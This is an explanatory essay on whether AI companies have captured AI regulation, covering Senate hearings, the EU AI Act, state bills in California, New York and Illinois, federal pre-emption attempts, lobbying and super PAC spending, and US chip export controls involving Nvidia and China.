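Wei and colleagues heard about agenda-setting more than any other method, and congressional hearings are one of the few places where outsiders can watch it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with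 American values.

Some claims seem to have lost their qualifications as they were repeated. At the first hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Several experts had called for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal dismissed the idea, saying "I don't think it's going to happen".

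It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from industry. To illustrate the belief in inevitability, Leach pairs a remark by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's comment that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony, and both men may have been repeating a cliché.

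Some people outside companies were also optimistic about AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a public letter calling for a pause, made the most extravagant claim about its benefits, putting their cash value at at least $14 quadrillion. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but the count is uncertain. The paper gives totals of both 16 and 21 witnesses, and its table classes Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who signed the same letter, as partly from the technology industry. Leach did not test whether the hearings affected any bill.

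### Can safety work help companies avoid regulation?

Sacks accuses Anthropic of using safety to get more regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the opposite complaint, that companies can use safety work to get less regulation. They borrow a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers sometimes design software to reduce the burden the law places on them. File-sharing networks, for example, were built in ways that made copyright hard to enforce.

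A company can avoid an existing law or influence a future one. As an example of avoidance, Yew and Judge discuss privacy-protecting methods such as encryption, which may also keep data from regulators. Google told the EU that its use of such methods would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset requirements.

Their main example of influencing future law is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. A company runs the tests itself and promises certain precautions if a model reaches a given result. Officials come to rely on the company's judgement of what is safe, and the voluntary promise makes a compulsory rule look less urgent. The company can also argue that the science is too young for detailed laws. Anthropic did so in 2024, when it told California that the "nascency" of AI evaluations was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

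Yew and Judge's argument is about how companies can use these tests. They do not measure how often this works, and they do not claim that the tests fail to make AI safer. A difficulty for their argument is that if tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, writing them into law would be a mistake, and a company that says so is right even if it benefits.

SB 53 only partly fits Yew and Judge's account. It relies on the developers' own safety frameworks, which is the kind of influence that account describes, but the developers can no longer drop those frameworks whenever they like.

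### What would prove capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. They say that anyone making the case for capture should first state what the public interest required, specifically enough to be proved wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

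Studies often treat agreement between a rule and a company's wishes as proof that the company influenced the rule. In his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Daniel Carpenter gives several other explanations for such agreement. Officials may be properly representing the people affected, or may have good reasons to give weight to particular features of a company or industry. The public and the industry may also want the same thing.

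Showing that a company gained is also not enough. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will nearly always find some. This is a problem for Stigler's view that one can work out the true purpose of a regulation from its effects.

Even a frank private letter may be weak evidence that an industry captured its regulator. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal commission regulating railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views and could be made useful to them. Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. A leaked email in which an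 AI executive boasted of controlling a new regulator would have the same weakness.

This standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss say that the American case that comes closest is probably the federal airline board, one of Stigler's own examples, and that even there the proof that airlines caused the policy "remains elusive". They accept that requiring evidence of intent may lead researchers to miss some real cases. The standard also applies to shared beliefs, so the faith in AI that senators showed in the Senate hearings would count as capture only if companies had deliberately encouraged it for their own benefit and the resulting policy had harmed the public.

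According to Birhane and colleagues, industry took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and each stage weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. If the public interest required those protections, a study could use the drafts to show that policy moved away from it. To show that companies were responsible, a good study would also need to establish what they asked for and when, whether the drafters had already planned the change, and who else wanted it.

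Failed requests would be just as informative. If the drafters usually refused requests that only companies supported and accepted those that governments or civil society groups also supported, company pressure was probably not decisive. The case for capture would be much stronger if the drafters regularly accepted requests that only companies supported.

Even proof that industry had captured a rule would not settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, and think that many regulations industry has bent in its favour still leave the public better off than no regulation would. They also warn against assuming that deregulation is the solution, because companies can be behind that too. They call company-driven deregulation "corrosive capture", the kind that most of the experts in 2024 were worried about.

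## Which AI rules have companies supported, and which have they fought?

The largest AI companies have opposed most strict AI bills, and several have asked the federal government to stop states from passing more. Anthropic has supported more regulation than its rivals, but in 2024 it too asked California to weaken a bill. Companies often accepted a law after legislators removed its toughest parts. This pattern fits the theory that companies capture regulation through weak rules better than the theory that they do so through strict ones, but it does not show that the companies caused the changes.

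### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on "high-risk" uses, and in 2022 lawmakers considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too. In a paper for EU officials, which *TIME* published the following year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not high-risk in itself. Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. Late in 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed self-regulation in place of binding rules for the most capable models, after lobbying by the French AI company Mistral.

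The companies got about half of what they wanted. The Act does not count general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but it gives their developers separate duties.

In July 2025 the companies had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed the whole code even though it published open-weight models, as Meta did at the time, so publishing such models might not by itself explain Meta's refusal.

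A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, many of which were due to start in August 2026. They will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, so industry got much of what it wanted. The European Commission attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply. Both the lobbying and the missing standards could have played a part. The postponement is weak evidence of what the big AI developers can get from the EU, because many of the companies that asked for the pause buy AI rather than develop it, and the duties on frontier models stayed in place.

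### California's two attempts

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, which eventually became law. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, opposed Wiener's California bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Andreessen Horowitz said it would hurt startups and open-weight developers. Sacks later made a similar criticism of Anthropic's proposals. But Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill.

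Anthropic would not support the bill as first written. It asked Wiener to drop plans for a new regulator and to focus enforcement on companies whose models had caused a catastrophe or were about to. Wiener accepted much of this. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it was not certain. The other companies still opposed the bill.

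Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also mentioned harm to innovation, which was closer to the companies' complaint. The companies got the result they wanted, but his main argument, taken at face value, supported a law covering more developers.

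Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. One version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's code or a federal agreement as complying with California's rules. The final law lets companies substitute a federal requirement for only one of its duties, the reporting of serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta spoke favourably of it after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs still thought it risked squeezing out startups and entrenching the biggest companies.

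### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amended law omits the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

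In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but the company's support came late. In June 2025 Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. By December Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the amended version, while also asking for a federal law.

Illinois revived the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have independent audits of catastrophic risk every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Amodei says that Anthropic also supported this law. The law counts against the view that industry always gets its way on audits, though a company that already pays for outside testing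 might want its rivals to have to do the same.

Audit requirements can also go wrong after they become law. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluation now mostly happens when a developer invites or pays for it, which gives the developer control over access and deadlines. They fear that an audit industry built on those terms will be open to capture by developers. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them.

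### The attempts to override state law

Several companies wanted the federal government to block state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and Google asked for federal pre-emption of state rules on frontier models. That June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously, which is evidence against the view that the biggest technology companies control AI policy.

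Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill later in the year and failed again. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

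An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal law to replace the states' laws. Colorado's AI law became the main test case in the courts, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. Hochul signed RAISE about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer. The threat of a federal lawsuit may still have had an effect, since it gives governors a reason to sign milder laws.

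In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, it would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

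The draft is a better test of companies' motives than the ten-year ban was, because it offers one national standard in exchange for audits, whereas the ban required nothing of companies. A company worried only about fifty different sets of rules should be willing to accept that exchange, but one that wants no rules should prefer the ban.

### Who spends the most on lobbying?

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, republished the first-quarter figures.

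| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI, spent only $190,000 in the first quarter. Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly spending first passed $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to an Axios report that TipRanks summarised.

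Meta again led Big Tech in lobbying spending from July to September 2026, with $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in those months, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That total isn't comparable with the table's figures. The Project says it was 23% higher than in the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for April to June, but the table's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million, so the two totals must cover different things.

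These sums don't show how much each company spent on AI regulation either, because Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* tried to isolate AI work and found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from it in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most.

The lobbying disclosures list topics but not positions. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, but the topics alone don't show whether the company wanted stricter or weaker standards. The spending figures show that the companies with the biggest lobbying budgets are mostly ones that fought SB 1047 or supported the ban on state laws. Anthropic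 outspends OpenAI, but Meta spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter.

### The election money

AI developers and a few leading individuals also gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

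Most of the spending came through two networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI has distanced itself from Brockman's donations, according to Gizmodo.

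Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, which is part of that network (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But Earle also reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing a candidate for Congress, so the ban may not have covered all of Anthropic's donations.

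That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The group said it supported regulation but that Congress should take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that the attack would deter other politicians from regulating AI.

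Groups with ties to Anthropic then outspent Bores's opponents by a wide margin. Stan puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* includes more committees with Anthropic ties and puts the total at $19.26 million. Bores's rivals used this support against him. In a debate, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies (Fortune, 2026).

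Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, who lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI safety rules, so the result shouldn't be read as a vote against AI regulation. He was also the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

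The industry also did badly in the midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most AI money spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, from two committees linked to Leading the Future, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent most of their money in competitive races on candidates who lost.

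Anger about AI was probably only part of the reason. It was a good year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans either AI network supported in close races lost, including those Public First backed. Leading the Future had also avoided many hard contests. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The money may have influenced legislators despite the election losses. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody will count that as a result of the spending. The threat of a large attack is worth more to an industry than any single seat if legislators believe in it, but they have less reason to believe in it after November.

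### Do the companies' positions fit capture?

The fight over SB 1047 is the clearest evidence against the theory that large AI companies seek regulatory capture through strict rules. It was the strictest of the state bills, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53 before the vote.

The theory works better when applied only to Anthropic. Anthropic, a leading developer, supported SB 53, while Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, complained that the law would entrench big companies, as Stigler would have expected. But Andreessen Horowitz doesn't represent small companies well. It has invested in OpenAI, and it objected to SB 53 even though the law exempts small developers from its main duties.

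Anthropic's later proposals give its critics more grounds for criticism. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and for government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. This is much closer than SB 53 to the approval queue Sacks warned about. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance, and they did. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

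Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. He thinks that changed when Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, showed it could find and exploit serious software flaws. But Anthropic also became far richer between 2024 and 2026 and can now afford compulsory testing much more easily, so its record fits both new evidence and financial interest as explanations. Nothing like the June proposal has become law, so even if the critics are right about Anthropic's motives, its attempt at regulatory capture has not succeeded.

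Capture through weak rules fits more of the record:

- Wiener limited enforcement in SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 53 lost its audits.
- RAISE lost its ban on dangerous releases and nine-tenths of its maximum fines.
- The EU put off its high-risk duties by a year or more.

Each change went in the direction that at least some companies had asked for. RAISE is probably the best candidate for capture, because legislators had already passed the stricter text and companies and their investors had criticised it. But to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, someone would have to show that the lost provisions served the public and that the companies' pressure caused their removal. Hochul could have had other reasons, such as wanting New York's rules to match California's or worrying about Trump's order.

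Some evidence also counts against the corporate-interest explanation. The companies that wanted pre-emption lost in Congress twice in 2025, and Illinois then added a costly duty. Companies also disagreed with each other, so legislators could often find a large AI company on either side of a question. Fortune reported that by late June, super PACs that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, against $22 million from those that favour lighter regulation. The claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which the head of an AI safety group made to the Project On Government Oversight, is therefore wrong.

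### Is the public driving the rules?

Politicians might also regulate AI because voters want them to. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said this, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. A 2026 Quinnipiac poll found even broader support for regulation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, nine in ten Americans favoured guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted compulsory independent safety standards for developers even if they slowed AI down.

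People can easily tell a pollster they support safety standards, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many would change their vote over them. Local votes are better evidence. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. But people have many reasons to dislike data centres. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. A politician could satisfy those voters by protecting their water supply and electricity bills without regulating frontier AI.

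Public demand plausibly explains why states kept passing AI laws despite pressure from companies and the White House, but it does not explain what the laws contain. Few voters have an opinion on whether audits should start in 2028 or 2030, and legislators listen to experts, advocates and companies on such details. The surveys also came too late to influence SB 53 or RAISE, which both became law in 2025.

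Public opinion is least useful for explaining Congress. If 86% of Americans want compulsory standards, a legislature that followed the polls would have passed some by now. Industry pressure may be part of the reason it hasn't, but Congress has also failed to pass much legislation unrelated to AI. Asked about the prospects for an AI law, the Republican senator Rick Scott replied, "Did we balance a budget?", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

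The president has not followed the polls either. Most voters said they wanted more government oversight of AI, and by September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk, were publicly asking for it too, but Trump led the opposition. Corporate interest may still be part of the explanation, because some of his largest donors, including Andreessen and Brockman, had been paying for the campaign for lighter rules.

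## How much of US AI policy does rivalry with China explain?

Rivalry with China is the best explanation for why the United States restricts exports of AI chips, because the restrictions cost some of its largest companies a lot of money. It explains much less well why the government has loosened those restrictions several times. Politicians and companies also cite rivalry when they oppose AI rules at home, but this argument serves the companies' interests, so it is hard to tell how much of domestic policy rivalry explains. Rivalry explains very little about state transparency laws or the EU's AI Act.

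The United States has tried to slow China down and speed up its own companies. It has restricted China's access to chips, trained models and the knowledge others can copy from them. At home, it has removed federal rules on AI and tried to block state ones.

### How the chip controls grew

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of them. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and computers that contain them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed the performance limits above which a chip needs a licence. In December 2024 it extended the controls to many more Chinese chip companies.

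Officials justified the controls mainly by military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay that opposes the controls, traces part of the policy to people worried about AI itself. AI safety researchers had argued that limiting access to computing power was a practical way to control dangerous AI, and Jack Clark co-wrote an influential 2018 report that discussed the idea. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, was a major donor to a Washington think tank whose former staff helped drive the controls from inside the government.

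If the essay is right, fear of dangerous AI helped produce the best-known policy of national rivalry, but a donation is weak evidence of why officials acted. Controls aimed at China also do nothing about an American company that loses control of its own model.

Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. For the first time, it also restricted models as well as hardware, by controlling the trained parameters of certain advanced closed models.

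The Trump administration then both tightened and loosened export controls. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In May it said it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25% charge, as Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported.

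The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. It began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may send China at most half as many of a given chip as it sends to US customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

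The Bureau called this change "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The government had also cited national security when it restricted these chips, so the official reasons don't distinguish a security policy from a commercial one.

### Renting chips abroad

The controls restricted chip shipments to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this.

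Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. The January rule covered chips of up to 21,000 units each, so about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips.

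Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limits on remote access. The rule also formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model parameters.

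The rule's official aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

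The way the rule came about is better evidence of motive than either statement. The Bureau's press release says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is very unusual. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the dispute behind this. Officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Commerce reportedly paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau, and it put off blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted action. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November, after the press revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

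If these reports are accurate, Nvidia's interests delayed enforcement in one department until officials elsewhere in the government stepped in. The scandal probably affected the timing of the remote-access rule but did not prompt it, since Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described the plan in August. By 12 November the rule also gave Commerce a way to answer its critics, as The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted.

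### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies have continued to release strong models. The Cairo Review's essay cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released in late 2024 and early 2025, as a sign that the controls do not work. But nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips. Clark made a similar point in 2025, saying that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute". His company lobbies for the controls, so he is not a neutral source, but his reasoning is sound.

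The best evidence that chips matter comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer. It expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This also implies that the earlier controls left Moonshot with a good deal of American computing power.

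Rhodium Group estimates that with strict enforcement of export controls and no H200 sales, the United States would have about 12 times as much total computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself. If the government instead lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

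All of this depends on enforcement. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Nvidia against the AI developers

Controls on chip exports to China are a good test of the rival accounts because they divide American companies. Nvidia loses sales, but developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may gain, since their Chinese competitors have less computing power and more chips may be left for American buyers. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to keep the controls strict.

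Nvidia has lobbied hard against limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Huang met Trump and Republican senators while technology executives were seeking favourable policies, including permission for limited chip sales to China (Fortune, 2025). Trump announced the H200 decision about a week later. The GAIN AI Act would have restricted chip sales, but that same month Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, as saying that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

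| Decision | Effect on Nvidia | Effect on US AI developers | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls, October 2022 | Lost sales | Small at the time | Security |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | Lost sales | Weaker Chinese competitors | Security |
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Gained customers | Mixed | Commercial interest and pressure from allies |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Gained sales | Stronger Chinese competitors | Commercial interest and government revenue |
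| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | May lose sales abroad | Weaker Chinese competitors | Security, with an exemption that helps American companies |

The H200 decision is the hardest to explain by security. Its defenders argue, as Huang does, that tighter controls push China to make its own chips faster, and that the United States would have more influence over a China that depended on American chips. But the 25% charge discourages the purchases that would create this dependence. If the chips are instead dangerous in Chinese hands, the charge doesn't make them any safer. The charge is much easier to explain if the government wanted the money.

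Critics suspect that Nvidia also bought influence. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked Huang about a dinner with Trump that reportedly cost $1 million a plate and about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom (Decoding Fox News (2026), in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Such gifts show that Nvidia wanted Trump's goodwill, but not that the company changed his mind on chips, and he banned the H20 in the same year.

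The developers' interests cannot explain why the controls began. The first rule came out in October 2022, before ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no product to protect from Chinese competition. By 2026 the developers were rich and influential, so their lobbying may have contributed to the latest tightening. Even so, it is hard to treat that lobbying as evidence for any one account, because Anthropic's position fits all three. The controls weaken its competitors and help the United States stay ahead. As Rhodium Group explains, they are also part of Anthropic's case for pacing, which holds that if AI is dangerous enough for American developers to slow down, they can reasonably do so only if China slows down too.

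### What Congress was about to do

By December 2026 the companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment were losing in Congress. House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

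- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

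Both parties support the measures, and Beijing denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). They would be costly for some companies, such as ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Nvidia has less to lose, since it has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips. Having less to lose may be one reason Huang no longer opposes the kind of bill Nvidia fought in 2025.

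The dispute over chip tracking suggests that companies sometimes exaggerate their technical objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that Nvidia could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). There is no written record of this, and tracking might be harder for the association's other members.

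Senators of both parties described a conflict between national security and profit. In her opening statement, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the three measures pass, security will explain policy better than Nvidia's interests do. The security explanation will be harder to separate from the interests of AI developers, who would benefit from the measures.

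### Copied models and free ones

Chip controls cannot stop a Chinese company from learning from a finished American model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

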